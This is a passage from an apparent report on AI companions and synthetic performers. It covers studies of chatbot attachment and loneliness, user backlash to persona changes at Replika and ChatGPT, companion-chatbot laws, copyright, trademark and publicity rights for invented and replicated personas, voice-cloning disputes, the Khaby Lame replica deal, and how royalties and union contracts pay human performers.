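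Kirk and colleagues ran the largest experiment on this question. They altered the internal workings of an open AI model to produce five versions, from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. For four weeks, 2,028 participants each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday, while another 1,506 had only one conversation. In the first session, participants rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the advantage had fallen to 4 points.

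People who talked to the warmer versions became more attached. They felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and became more interested in having an AI companion in future. Warmth did not measurably improve their emotional health or social connection. Across the whole experiment, 23 per cent of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Firms that sell subscriptions could profit from this, because customers may keep paying for something they enjoy less each week. Ratings from first conversations overstate how much people will like a warm companion a month later.

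Attachment peaked at moderate warmth, and the warmest version put some people off. However, participants had not sought a companion, and they chatted for only a few minutes a day, far less than many Character.AI users do. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a trial that assigned people to chat with Replika or play word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks later, according to the review, the word games were more habit-forming than Replika, which is evidence against calling companions addictive for everybody.

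Zhao and colleagues instead paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, one group for two weeks and the other for a day. Software blocked more than 30 assistants. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. They also met more people face to face. Two weeks after the experiment, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, though only 442 people answered the final survey.

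This is evidence that AI can crowd out human company, but not that AI companionship in particular does. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and a fifth had never used it socially. Some said they had begun asking friends and colleagues for help they would otherwise have got from ChatGPT. Participants also knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness, so their expectations may explain part of the small effect.

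*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the longest study of people who use companions, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used chatbots more intensively, or confided in them more, spent less time with other people, and those who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. The associations are weak, and the study cannot show whether chatbot use led to less time with other people, since people with few friends may turn to a chatbot for that reason. More than 60 per cent of the original group did not answer the second survey.

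The results conflict less than they seem to, because people feel relief after single conversations, but over weeks and months the effect disappears or turns slightly negative. The longer studies found neither a lasting benefit that would justify the attachment nor a large average harm. Averages may hide serious harm to a few people, which is the focus of most of the regulation.

### What happened when Replika changed

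On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that children could access sexual content. The company had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide revenue. It strengthened its age checks and removed erotic role-play, which had been a paid feature, for users everywhere. The companions now answered users' advances with "let's change the subject". About half of Replika's users considered themselves to be in a romantic relationship with their companion.

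De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 Reddit posts from January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the change to 141 a day after it, while positive posts rose from about 24 to 60. Nothing similar happened in the same weeks of 2022, or after another Replika update in June 2023. Some users described heartbreak and rejection, and the forum's moderators posted links to suicide prevention services. The posts do not measure how many users suffered, because people who write on Reddit are probably more attached than the average customer, and angry customers write more.

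Surveys suggest why the reaction was so strong. Among 101 Replika users recruited on Reddit, the average participant felt closer to the companion than to a close friend, though less close than to a close family member. Another 120 rated how much they would mourn losing various things for ever. On a 100-point scale, Replika scored 64, a pet 75 and a favourite brand 47.

On 24 March, seven weeks after the order, Replika's parent company let people who had joined before February restore their old companion. Customers had some power as a group, since they could complain in public and cancel, but very little individually. A lifetime subscription cost $299.99, as much as 15 months at the monthly price, and anyone who had bought one could not threaten to stop paying.

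OpenAI met the same reaction in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and the company brought the old model back but later set a final shutdown for 13 February 2026, according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events*.

The owner of a companion can rewrite its personality overnight. A human star can change her manner or retire, but her record company can't do this to her. Owners of companions make such changes fairly often. Do and colleagues found 30 cases on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026, including 11 in which a companion, a model or a whole service disappeared. In 20 of the 30, the owner gave users no adequate warning. Across the 19 cases with enough data, the odds that a post in the app's Reddit communities expressed anxiety immediately rose by about 10 per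 cent, and the odds for suicidal thoughts by about 11 per cent, though the second estimate is uncertain. Loneliness rose more where the owner offered no help, such as a way to export conversations. Most cases were included only because users had visibly objected, so an ordinary update probably does less harm.

Such a change also hurts the owner. A user's history with a companion makes a rival's discount unattractive, and the user loses that history when the companion no longer seems like the same person. An owner therefore has a commercial reason to keep a persona stable, though a regulator or a shortage of money may force a change.

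### Rules that affect the business

Safety and legal pressure accounted for 15 of the 30 changes. Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended chat in November 2025, after lawsuits over the deaths of young people. The ban was expensive for a site where more than half of visitors were 24 or younger.

California's law on companion chatbots, Senate Bill 243, took effect in January 2026. Operators must tell users that they are talking to software if the users might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for people who express suicidal thoughts. Every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. New York has required similar reminders for users of all ages since November 2025. A reminder every three hours hardly affects someone who talks for 80 minutes a day, so these rules mainly reach the heaviest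 users.

Compliance costs may affect which companies enter the market more than how they design their apps. Detecting signs of suicidal thinking and getting legal advice cost a small app nearly as much as a large one. If they cost $60,000 a year, they would use up all the revenue of an average app outside the top tenth, but only 0.2 per cent of Character.AI's. App stores can be stricter than governments. SpicyChat and Talkie disappeared from Apple's store, and SpicyChat's customers had to use its website instead.

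### Licensed celebrities and invented characters

A companion based on a celebrity starts with an audience, which an invented one has to build. The unlicensed imitations on Character.AI suggest how much demand there is. Users had 2.2 billion chats with characters based on real people, such as K-pop singers, influencers and athletes. That is only about a tenth of all chats with characters from recognisable fandoms, and no real person appears in the top ten. Fictional characters may be easier to play because nobody can compare them with a living original. A licensed version with the celebrity's own voice might do better.

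Meta tried something close to this in September 2023, when it introduced 28 AI characters on Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp. Several had the faces of paid celebrities, including Kendall Jenner and Snoop Dogg, but different names and personalities. Jenner's character, for example, was called Billie. Meta withdrew the celebrity characters within a year. Poor distribution does not explain the failure, since the characters had an enormous potential audience and needed no separate app. But they did not claim to be the celebrities, so fans who wanted to talk to Jenner were offered a different character with her face.

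Selling companionship through a faithful replica of a celebrity risks her reputation on remarks that neither she nor the replica's owner has seen. Mourinho's representatives could approve what his replica said in Coca-Cola's World Cup series before anyone heard it, but nobody can do that for millions of private conversations. If an invented character says something offensive, it embarrasses only its owner.

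A celebrity licence also has to attract enough extra subscribers to cover its fee. Suppose a companion brings in $10 a month per subscriber and costs $3 to run. If the character is invented, no performer is paid and the owner keeps $7. If the owner pays a celebrity 20 per cent of revenue for the licence, it keeps $5 and needs 40 per cent more subscribers to make the same profit.

The celebrity's fee could rise or fall over time. Her name matters most at the beginning, when it persuades people to try the companion, so the owner might argue for a lower fee at renewal because subscribers now stay for their own history with the companion. But the owner cannot replace her face and voice without risking what happened at Replika. If she is free to refuse a new contract, she can ask for more as users grow more attached, even though she has never spoken to any of them.

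## What can a firm own in a likeness or an invented persona?

A celebrity can refuse to renew a licence because the law gives her some control over the use of her face and voice. An invented character cannot refuse, so the firm behind it keeps the money it earns. But no single law lets the firm stop others from copying the persona or making something very like it. Firms instead combine copyright, trademarks, contracts and secrecy, and even these together leave gaps.

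### Copyright needs a human author

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register copyright in a picture and named his AI system as its only author. The US Copyright Office refused, and in 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. According to Joralemon, the court relied on the wording of the copyright statute, in which "author" means a human being.

Because Thaler had named no human author, the court did not have to decide how much a person must contribute. In 2023, the Copyright Office had considered a graphic novel, *Zarya of the Dawn*, for which a person had written the text and an image generator had made the pictures. The office decided that copyright covered the text and the author's selection of material, but not the pictures themselves.

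Suppose a firm creates a singer. A writer invents her life story and writes her lyrics, an image generator produces her face from a short prompt, and a music generator composes and sings the songs. Copyright covers the story and the lyrics, but a rival could probably print the singer's face on T-shirts or put new words to her tunes without paying anybody.

A firm gets more protection when humans do more of the creative work. If it first pays an illustrator to design the character, it can acquire the copyright in the drawing, because the drawing has a human author. That copyright still applies when software puts the character into new poses. American courts also protect a character apart from any one picture of it, if the character is distinctive enough. A cartoon singer with Hatsune Miku's long turquoise pigtails passes that test more easily than a realistic young woman with brown hair, who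 looks like thousands of real people. The synthetic performers that most resemble human stars may therefore be the hardest to protect.

Plansky suggests that a virtual celebrity able to perform without human animators would have to count as software, which its owner could license. Copyright would then protect the parts of the program that people wrote, but not everything the program produces. A rival that didn't copy the code could still train its own model to perform the same way.

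Even a persona made entirely by people has no protection for its style. Copyright covers particular expression, not ideas or styles, as Liang and Lu explain in *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (2026), so a new song infringes only if it is "substantially similar" to protected parts of an old one. Human singers have always had this problem, but it matters more now because software can produce hundreds of new songs in a singer's style without copying any of the singer's own songs.

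### Names, contracts and secrets

A trademark is a name, logo or other sign that identifies who supplies a product. It needs no human author, and the owner can renew it every ten years for as long as it stays in use. Cuntz, Lutes and Sahli (2025), in *Elvis' Ghost or Digital Replica?*, note that Elvis Presley's estate holds his name as a trademark and the oldest filing dates from 1956.

The owner of the virtual influencer Miquela could sue a rival that launched another one under the same name, because followers might confuse the two. A trademark would be of little use against a character with the same voice and manner but a new name and face. More generally, Joralemon writes, trademark law can stop a firm from falsely attributing its work to someone else but cannot make it credit the people whose work it uses. In *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003), the Supreme Court held that the "origin"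 of goods means the producer of the physical product, not the author of the ideas in it.

A trademark is worth most when the persona has a loyal following, because fans will look for the name. People who only want soft piano music to work to will hardly notice the name on it.

Contracts fill some of the gaps, but they bind only the people who agree to them. A firm needs a contract with every illustrator, songwriter and voice actor who worked on the persona, or someone else may own part of it. A contract can also forbid the firm's customers to copy a character, but it doesn't bind a stranger who hears the character's songs on another site.

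A firm can also keep its model, its training recordings and the character's unpublished story secret. Secrecy protects the firm from thieves and departing employees, but not from a rival who listens to the published songs and builds something similar. A singer earns money only by performing in public, which gives imitators plenty of material. AI companions are easier to protect through secrecy because the owner keeps each user's history with a companion on its servers, where competitors cannot see it.

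### A person's right in her own identity

The right of publicity is a person's legal right to control commercial use of their name, image, voice or likeness. A person has this right without having authored anything. According to Loyola University Chicago's *Digital Twins and the Right of Publicity*, someone who sues must generally show that the other party used a recognisable part of her identity for a commercial purpose without permission.

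A firm can buy the use of this right. In January 2026, Khaby Lame, a TikTok performer with more than 160 million followers, sold his company to Rich Sparkle Holdings in a deal valued at $975 million. Loyola University Chicago describes the main asset as permission to build and use an AI replica of Lame. That permission is valuable only if other firms need it too. If anyone could lawfully make a replica of Lame, the buyer would have paid mostly for his cooperation.

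Publicity rights are hard to value. In a tax case over Michael Jackson's estate, the two sides' valuations of his publicity rights ranged from about $2,000 to more than $430 million. The court valued them at roughly $4 million.

The United States has no federal right of publicity, and state laws differ widely. More than half of the states recognise the right during a person's life, by Cuntz and colleagues' count, but only 20 recognise it after death. Living in a state that recognises the right may not be enough to protect someone, because the applicable law often depends on where the imitator acted rather than where the victim lives.

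State rules on the likenesses of dead performers can differ in ways that look arbitrary. California gives heirs control of a resident's likeness for 70 years after death. Plansky notes that a producer therefore needed permission from James Dean's estate to recreate him digitally, but not from Marilyn Monroe's, because the courts regarded her as a New Yorker. New York created a posthumous right in 2021, but it covers only people who died after the change, so it does not help Monroe's heirs. Dean died in 1955, so California's 70 years have now run out for him.

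The right must also leave room for free speech. California's highest court held in 2001 that the right gives way when a work adds enough creative material to become more than a celebrity's likeness. Joralemon thinks this test fits AI poorly. A generated film can contain a lot of new material and still attract its audience with a face the producer had no permission to use.

### Three disputes about voices

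In the 1980s, Ford's advertising agency asked the singer Bette Midler to perform one of her songs in a car commercial. She declined, so the agency hired one of her former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler as possible. Ford had permission to use the song, and the commercial did not show Midler's face or mention her name. An appeals court nevertheless ruled in *Midler v. Ford* (1988) that she could sue, because a voice is "as distinctive and personal as a face". A jury later awarded her $400,000.

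The ruling covered the deliberate imitation of a widely known singer's distinctive voice to sell a product. The same court later applied the right to Vanna White, a game-show presenter, after Samsung ran an advertisement with a robot that evoked her. In both cases the claim depended on the audience recognising the star, so an unknown singer could not have won.

**Lehrman v. Lovo.** The voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage are not famous. According to their complaint, anonymous clients on the freelance site Fiverr paid them $1,200 and $400 for recordings, supposedly for research and test scripts. The clients worked for Lovo, a company that sells AI-generated speech. The actors say Lovo then cloned their voices and offered the clones to its customers under invented names.

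In July 2025, a federal court in New York rejected the claim that Lovo's clones of the actors' voices infringed copyright, because copyright in a recording does not cover a new recording that merely imitates the sound. It also rejected the claim of false endorsement under trademark law, because Lovo was selling the voices as products, not using them to suggest that the actors recommended the company. The court let the actors continue with their claims under New York's right of publicity, but it did not decide whether Lovo was liable.

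If a rival clones an invented singer's voice, the singer's owner has no copyright claim over the imitation, and the singer has no right of publicity because it is not a person. A firm that wants legal protection for a synthetic voice may do best to base it on a real one, as Crypton Future Media did when it used Saki Fujita's voice for Hatsune Miku. The real person would have a claim against imitators, but could also bargain with the firm.

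**Scarlett Johansson and OpenAI.** In September 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the actress Scarlett Johansson to voice ChatGPT, and she said no. The following May, the company demonstrated a voice called Sky. Many listeners thought it sounded like Johansson in *Her*, a 2013 film in which she voices an AI companion, and Altman posted the word "her" on the day of the demonstration. Johansson's lawyers wrote to OpenAI twice to ask how it had made the voice, and OpenAI withdrew it within about a week. The company said Sky was the natural voice of another actress, whom it had cast before it approached Johansson.

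Johansson did not sue, so no court has decided who was right. Altman's request and his post would have helped her show that the imitation was deliberate, as in Midler's case, but the earlier casting would have helped OpenAI. If Johansson had won, the other actress could have lost work because her own voice resembled a star's.

Johansson also got a result much faster than Lehrman and Sage. Her lawyers needed only two letters to get Sky withdrawn, while Lehrman and Sage had been in court for more than a year before they learned which of their claims could proceed.

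### New rules on replicas and disclosure

In a public database of takedown notices, complaints that mention deepfakes grew by 16 per cent a month between October 2022 and January 2024. Cuntz and colleagues put the annual growth at 195 per cent, an almost threefold rise, but 16 per cent a month compounds to almost sixfold in a year. Several legislatures have responded with rules written for AI.

| Place | Main rules | Position in early December 2026 |
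|---|---|---|
| Tennessee | Property right in a person's voice, including AI simulations | In force since July 2024 |
| California | Limits on contracts for replicas; heirs' consent for replicas of the dead | In force since January 2025 |
| New York | Limits on contracts for replicas; disclosure of synthetic performers in advertisements | In force since January 2025 and June 2026 |
| United States | Federal right in voice and likeness (NO FAKES Act) | Not law |
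| Denmark | Ban on sharing realistic AI copies of people without consent | Bill introduced in October 2026 |

Tennessee's ELVIS Act covers any voice that listeners can readily identify as a particular person's, whether or not that person is famous. The right lasts at least ten years after death, and longer if the heirs keep using it commercially. Platforms and toolmakers that help people clone voices without permission can also be liable, which matters because the person who made a clone may be anonymous or have no money.

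California's contract rule deals with performers who sign away too much. A clause that lets a replica do work the performer could have done in person is unenforceable if it doesn't describe the intended uses reasonably specifically, unless a lawyer or a union represented the performer. New York has a similar rule. Neither state sets a price, so a performer with little bargaining power can still agree to a clear contract that pays very little.

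New York's advertising law is unusual because it covers invented personas, which viewers would not recognise as any real person. An advertiser who knows that an advertisement contains a synthetic performer must disclose this conspicuously or face a fine of $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. The fine is tiny for a national campaign, though an advertiser may care more about the embarrassment. AI labels have mixed effects on audiences, so disclosure alone is unlikely to bring much work back to human actors.

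The NO FAKES Act would replace the patchwork of state rules with a national minimum or standard. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June 2026 (McDermott, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*, 2026). Platforms would have to take down replicas that the person portrayed had not licensed (Roll Call, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026). On 30 September, Senator Marsha Blackburn tried to pass the bill in the full Senate, but Ted Cruz, a fellow Republican, blocked it on his own (Raw Story, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*, 2026).

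The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, objected to the 2025 version. It warned of a "digital heckler's veto", in which a single complaint could lead a platform to remove lawful speech. This is a serious objection to any takedown rule, because platforms risk a lawsuit if they wrongly keep a replica online but usually lose very little if they wrongly remove a parody.

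Denmark's bill tries to limit this problem by exempting satire, parody, and political or social criticism, unless they amount to misinformation that seriously endangers others. The bill follows a political agreement of June 2025, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, wants technology companies to remove unlawful copies quickly and hopes the law can take effect at the new year (B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026)). Somebody turned a picture of Stampe into a video without consent, which shows that unauthorized copying is not confined to entertainers.

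### What happens when the right ends at death

If control over a likeness is valuable, losing it should change how people manage and promote a celebrity. Cuntz and colleagues tested this using changes in five states' laws. Hawaii introduced a right of publicity that continues after death in 2009, Alabama and Virginia in 2015, Arkansas in 2016 and New York in 2021. The right passed to heirs only if the person died after their state's change. A New York musician who died in 2020 and another who died in 2022 might have had similar careers, but only the second one's heirs could control the use of her face.

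The researchers collected Google search data from 2004 to 2023 for 1,099 writers, musicians, presenters and other public figures who lost the right, and 219 who kept it. They compared searches for each group before and after death, allowing for differences between states and years. Their main estimates cover the year of death and the next two years, when public interest usually rises.

Losing the right reduced searches by 15 per cent. Searches for people who kept the right rose by about 28 per cent after their deaths, compared with about 9 per cent for people who lost it.

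Cuntz and colleagues could not observe why. The most likely explanation is that an estate spends less on promotion when anyone can sell the T-shirts. Their advertising data fit this explanation. Across all 50 states, advertisers paid 13 per cent more per click for the names of people without publicity rights, and competition for those names was 4 per cent more intense. But this comparison did not use a change in the law, so other differences between states may explain the result.

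Estates without the right relied more on other laws. They registered almost five times as many copyrights as estates with the right and sent about 17 times as many takedown notices. The absolute differences are small, because the average person in the data had only 0.15 registrations and 0.04 notices a year. Most of the gap comes from estates that kept the right and used copyright less. The study estimates that their registrations fell by 78 per cent after death and their notices by 91 per cent. Estates that lost the right kept registering at about the same rate as before and sent roughly 55 per cent more notices.

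The pattern is similar for trademarks. About 8.6 per cent of people without publicity rights had ever registered their names as trademarks, compared with 2.5 per cent of those with such rights.

The finding on popularity is plausible but less certain than its margin of error, from about 6 to 22 per cent, suggests. The researchers calculated the margin by state, and five states are too few for that method to be reliable. Everyone who kept the right died later than the people in the same state who lost it, but Cuntz and colleagues looked for changes in the kinds of celebrities who lived in these states and found none that would explain the result. Searches are also only a rough guide to income.

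The owner of an invented persona is in much the same position as an estate without publicity rights, and should also rely heavily on trademarks and copyright. But the owner may have less copyright protection, because a music generator, unlike Elvis Presley, is not a human author. If imitators can freely enter the market, the owner has less reason to spend money making the persona famous.

### Which imitators the law can stop

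A performer's options against an imitator depend on what the imitator copies and how well known the performer is. The table shows the main protection in the United States.

| What the imitator does | Invented persona | Famous performer | Unknown performer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells songs under the same name | Trademark | Trademark or right of publicity | Right of publicity in some states |
| Copies the face | Copyright, if a person designed a distinctive character | Right of publicity in most states | Right of publicity in some states |
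| Clones the voice with software | Very little | Right of publicity in many states | Right of publicity in some states |
| Hires a human soundalike | Very little | Right of publicity where courts follow *Midler* | Very little |
| Copies the style under a new name and face | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Only the last kind of imitator is legally safe everywhere, and it is also the cheapest kind to make with AI. The ten imitators that took most of the leader's audience in the earlier example would be lawful if they had their own names, faces and voices. The owner of a hit persona can stop forgeries but still has to compete with personas that are merely similar.

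An unknown performer has fewer rights than a star, and the ones she has are harder to use. She must discover the copy and prove that it is recognisably hers, which is difficult if nobody knew her voice. If a licence for her voice would have cost $1,200 and a lawsuit costs $100,000, suing is not worthwhile unless the law provides generous damages or makes the loser pay the winner's legal fees. A firm can also blend the voices of a hundred unknown singers into one that resembles none of them, which leaves none of the singers with a clear claim.

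Joralemon makes a similar argument about brands. The New York Times can sue a company that puts the newspaper's name on invented articles, but a freelance journalist has no comparable asset. Joralemon proposes that the Library of Congress act as a public "digital notary", so that people would not depend on private platforms to prove where a work came from. This would help an unknown singer show that she is real, but it would not stop anyone from imitating her.

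### A rule against depending on one creator

Liang and Lu propose a test that would treat some imitations of style as infringement. An AI-generated work would infringe an existing work if the AI could not have produced it without that work in its training data, whether or not the two are alike. The test is not current law, and they intend it to supplement the existing rules.

Suppose voices differ only in huskiness, on a scale from 0 to 10, and an AI can produce any voice between the least and most husky in its training data. It trains on five singers, at 1, 4, 5, 6 and 10, so it can produce any voice from 1 to 10. Without the singer at 10, it could produce nothing above 6, so every voice above 6 infringes her rights. Likewise, every voice below 4 infringes the rights of the singer at 1. Only the voices from 4 to 6, which make up 22 per cent of the AI's range, are free for anyone to use.

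As more singers enter the training data, the free share tends to grow, because fewer voices depend on any one person. How much it grows depends on how often a very unusual singer appears. Liang and Lu prove that if extreme works are rare enough (a "light-tailed" distribution), the free share approaches 100 per cent. If the distribution is heavy-tailed, a new work can still be far more extreme than all earlier ones, however many there are, and the rule continues to restrict what AI may produce.

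The gap between the most extreme work and the next one shows the difference. In an exponential distribution, which is light-tailed, the second most extreme of 1,000 works is on average about 87 per cent as far out as the most extreme, and with a million works the figure is 93 per cent. In a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1, it is 50 per cent on average in both cases. About half of what the AI can produce would then depend on a single creator. (Liang and Lu prove the light-tailed result for a broad class of AI systems, but they support the heavy-tailed one only with a Pareto example.)

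We cannot tell from unequal incomes which case applies to singers. A star with a hundred times as many streams as her rivals may have a voice much like theirs, and the proposed rule would then give her almost no protection. It would protect a singer whose voice is truly unusual, even if she has few fans.

Applying the rule would be expensive, because the most direct test is to retrain the AI without the singer's recordings and see whether it can still produce the disputed song. Liang and Lu suggest cheaper tests, such as checking whether other models trained without her recordings can produce something similar.

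Delay in enforcing the protection would also weaken it. Suppose an imitator releases a voice at 9, nobody stops it, and later systems train on it. Those systems can then reach 9 without the original singer, so the free range grows from 4–6 to 4–9, or 56 per cent of the total. Rivals can therefore make their later imitations lawful by releasing enough imitations early on.

The result changes if one firm owns both the original voice and the imitation. Liang and Lu also consider claims on behalf of a group of works, and with neither voice, the AI could again reach only 6. A firm could therefore keep outsiders from closely imitating its star by making near-copies itself, but not if rivals made them. The firm's copy would have to count as a protected work, though, and under the human-authorship rule a voice made entirely by software would not.

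## Who is paid when a synthetic performer works?

A singer with a legal right over her voice can ask for money before a firm copies it. The other people behind a synthetic performance get whatever their contracts provide, and most musicians whose recordings trained the software have no contract with its maker.

### Where a hundred dollars goes

Suppose a synthetic singer's songs account for $100 of a streaming service's revenue. The service keeps about $33 and pays out $67 in royalties. A distributor might take $7 of that, which leaves $60 for the owner of the persona. The owner then pays for the music generator, any lyricist or designer, and the voice if it belongs to somebody.

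| Whose voice is on the song | Service | Distributor or label | Producer | Human singer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An invented singer's | $33 | $7 | $60 | $0 |
| A replica, licensed for half the royalties | $33 | $7 | $30 | $30 |
| An independent singer's own | $33 | $7 | – | $60 |
| A signed singer's own, at a 20 per cent royalty | $33 | $54 | – | $13 |

(The distributor's fee and the label's royalty rate are assumptions, and the table leaves out songwriters.)

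The human share is zero in the first row and 30 per cent in the second. A singer who licenses her voice can therefore earn more of each dollar than one who records for a label, even though she doesn't perform the songs. But she is paid only when a song's maker chooses her voice over a free one.

The maker of the music generator is paid earlier, by producers instead of listeners. *What's a Credit Worth?* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) puts Suno's annual recurring revenue at $300 million. Wu and colleagues' estimate for all AI music on Spotify works out at about $32 million a year. If Spotify has 30 per cent of the market for AI music, as it does for recorded music in general, listening brings in about $107 million a year worldwide. People therefore appear to pay Suno alone far more to make songs than all AI music earns from being played, and the largest income in AI music so far goes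 to a supplier of tools. This isn't necessarily a bad bargain for Suno's subscribers, since many of them make songs for fun and never release them.

### Agencies, labels and licensed voices

Two listed Japanese companies, Cover and Anycolor, publish accounts that show what owning invented personas is worth. Their stars are animated characters who chat, sing and play games in live video. The company owns the character, and a person, usually anonymous, supplies the voice and, through motion capture, the movements. Because a human gives every performance, these characters are not synthetic performers, but they are owned in much the same way.

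Cover had sales of about 43 billion yen in the year to March 2025 and an operating profit of 8 billion. Anycolor had almost the same sales in the year to April 2025, but its operating profit was 16 billion. The owners' margins were therefore about 18 per cent at Cover and 38 per cent at Anycolor, which left at most 82 and 62 per cent of sales for everyone else. Performers received only part of that, because merchandise is the largest source of sales at both companies and some of the money pays for manufacturing and shipping.

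An agency that replaced its performers with software could also keep their share of the income if the fans stayed, but they may not. In 2019 the owner of Kizuna AI, one of the first characters of this type, added new voice actors to the role. Fans objected, and the owner later gave the newcomers their own characters. The owner had the legal right to change the voice, but the audience had become attached to a performer whose name it didn't officially know. That attachment gives her some bargaining power, which a voice generated by software from the start would never have.

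Record companies have begun to sign the people who make AI singers. In 2025, Hallwood Media signed Telisha Jones, the poet behind Xania Monet, after a bidding war with offers that reportedly reached $3 million. That is about 45 times the persona's Spotify earnings by that October, as estimated from MusicRadar's figures, so the bidders were paying for expected hits or for publicity. Hallwood had already signed a Suno user called imoliver. Both are paid as writers or producers. Jones does not sing on the records, so her advance adds nothing to the share paid to human performers, and a session singer who might once have recorded her lyrics gets nothing.

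Some singers let other people make songs with AI models of their voices in return for a share of the royalties. Pons, Zukowski and colleagues (2025), in *Music and Artificial Intelligence*, collected 337 works by musicians who use AI and found three artists, Holly Herndon, Grimes and Sevdaliza, who had released such models. Each asks for around half the royalties. Herndon also proposed that holders of a digital token vote on how others may use her voice.

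A producer who pays half the royalties for a voice needs twice the revenue to keep as much as he would with a free, invented voice. A famous singer may well double a song's audience, but a good, unknown session singer almost certainly won't, so nobody offers her half. The voice actors in the Lovo case say they each received one small payment.

### The Khaby Lame deal

The largest sum attached to a digital replica is the $975 million price in the sale of Khaby Lame's company. That price is a poor guide to what a likeness is worth, because it was to be paid in shares and the sale may never have closed.

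Rich Sparkle Holdings announced in a press release dated 11 January that it had completed its purchase of Step Distinctive Limited, which manages Khaby Lame's business (*ANPA.US Closes Acquisition of TikTok Icon Khaby Lame’s Core Company*, 2026). According to Fortune (2026), the deal covered his product endorsements, his online sales and a digital twin, an AI replica that could use his image, voice and behaviour to make new videos in several languages. Rich Sparkle would have exclusive use of the twin for 36 months.

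Rich Sparkle was an unusual buyer. NDTV reports that it had revenue of less than $6 million in 2024, from designing and printing financial documents. It had listed on Nasdaq in July 2025 at an implied value of about $50 million. A Chinese live-selling company, Anhui Xiaoheiyang, was to run the operation.

Rich Sparkle announced that annual sales could reach $4 billion. That figure was for sales of goods, and the sellers keep only a commission on those. To reach it, Lame's twin would have needed about 520 sessions a year, or ten a week, as successful as the one by Luo Yonghao's replicas.

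Step Distinctive's side was to receive 75 million new shares, worth $975 million at $13 each. TheWrap's *TikTok’s Biggest Star Watched His $975 Million AI Deal Fizzle Out* reports that the share price reached $150 within days of the announcement but had fallen to $8.52 by April. By then, several large brokers had restricted or blocked trading in the shares, and Lame had removed the company's stock symbol from his profiles.

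The company's filings with the American securities regulator do not match its press release. In one, the company said the agreement would become void unless certain conditions were met or waived by 28 February, according to Complex. In another, on 31 March, it still described the purchase as incomplete, pending an investigation of the business and the stock exchange's approval, TheWrap reports. Perhaps the parties had extended the deadline.

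The share count is better evidence than either side's statements. Equibles' *Rich Sparkle Holdings Ltd*, a page of market data from late May, lists 15.1 million shares, far fewer than the 75 million that Lame's side alone was to receive. On 31 August the share price was $3.98 and the company was worth about $55 million, according to Benzinga's *Rich Sparkle Holdings* (2026). That implies about 14 million shares, so it seems the company still had not issued the new shares. The company was also worth roughly what it had been when it joined the exchange, before its dealings with Lame.

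If he had received the shares, his side would have owned 83 per cent of Rich Sparkle. At the August value, that stake would have been worth about $46 million, less than 5 per cent of the announced price, unless investors thought his business made the company more valuable.

Two of the people TheWrap interviewed suspected a pump-and-dump scheme, in which insiders talk up a cheap share and then sell it. They pointed to the share's price movements and the buyer's obscurity, which are far from proof, and one of them doubted that Lame would have known about such a scheme. Digiday's *The Rundown* reported that Lame had still not spoken about the deal in June.

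Edward Klaris, a lawyer who spoke to TheWrap, thinks creators should insist on guaranteed payments and minimum royalties. A performer who takes shares instead is betting on the company as well as her replica, and the company may be a much worse bet. One reason to have a union is that most performers have less choice than Lame did.

### What the actors' union has negotiated

SAG-AFTRA's 2023 agreement with the film and television studios, which ran until 30 June 2026, treated a copy of a real actor very differently from an invented performer.

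| What the producer used | What it had to do first | What it had to pay |
|---|---|---|
| A replica made with the actor's help | Give notice, normally 48 hours before a scan, and get consent to a reasonably specific use | The days the actor would have worked in person |
| A replica made from existing footage | Get the actor's consent | Whatever the actor could negotiate |
| A synthetic performer in a human role | Notify the union and let it bargain | No set amount |

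If an actress earned $1,200 a day and her replica did work that would have taken her five days, the producer owed her $6,000. The producer could save on travel, sets and waiting around, but not on her fee.

An invented actress such as Tilly Norwood had no fee for the rules to protect. The studio had to talk to the union, which could ask for money or for human jobs, but the agreement set no minimum if they failed to reach a deal. Because the rules made replicas as expensive as people, they gave cost-conscious producers a reason to invent a performer instead. That incentive could matter a great deal for a small part, such as a bartender with two lines, but it hardly matters for a leading role, where the star's name sells the film.

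Other SAG-AFTRA contracts remain in force in December 2026. The Sound Recordings Code, which covers the major record labels until the end of the year, reserves the words "artist" and "singer" for human beings. Before a label releases a recording that uses a replica of an artist's voice, it must get the artist's consent, describe the intended use and pay at least a minimum. The video game agreement that members ratified in July 2025 also requires consent and disclosure, and lets performers suspend their consent to new replica material during a strike. Without that right, a strike would put little pressure on an employer that could carry on with copies of the strikers.

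These contracts don't bind a printing company in Hong Kong or a teenager with a Suno subscription, but state laws on consent can. They also give little to the thousands of people who never worked for a producer but whose recordings its software was trained on.

### When payment for training data costs creators their customers

In late 2025, Universal Music settled its lawsuit against the music generator Udio and licensed its catalogue to the company, and Warner Music made similar agreements with Udio and Suno. As with streaming, the money goes to the labels first. Many people want the law to guarantee creators a payment. Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026) show in *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* how such a guarantee could leave creators richer but with fewer customers.

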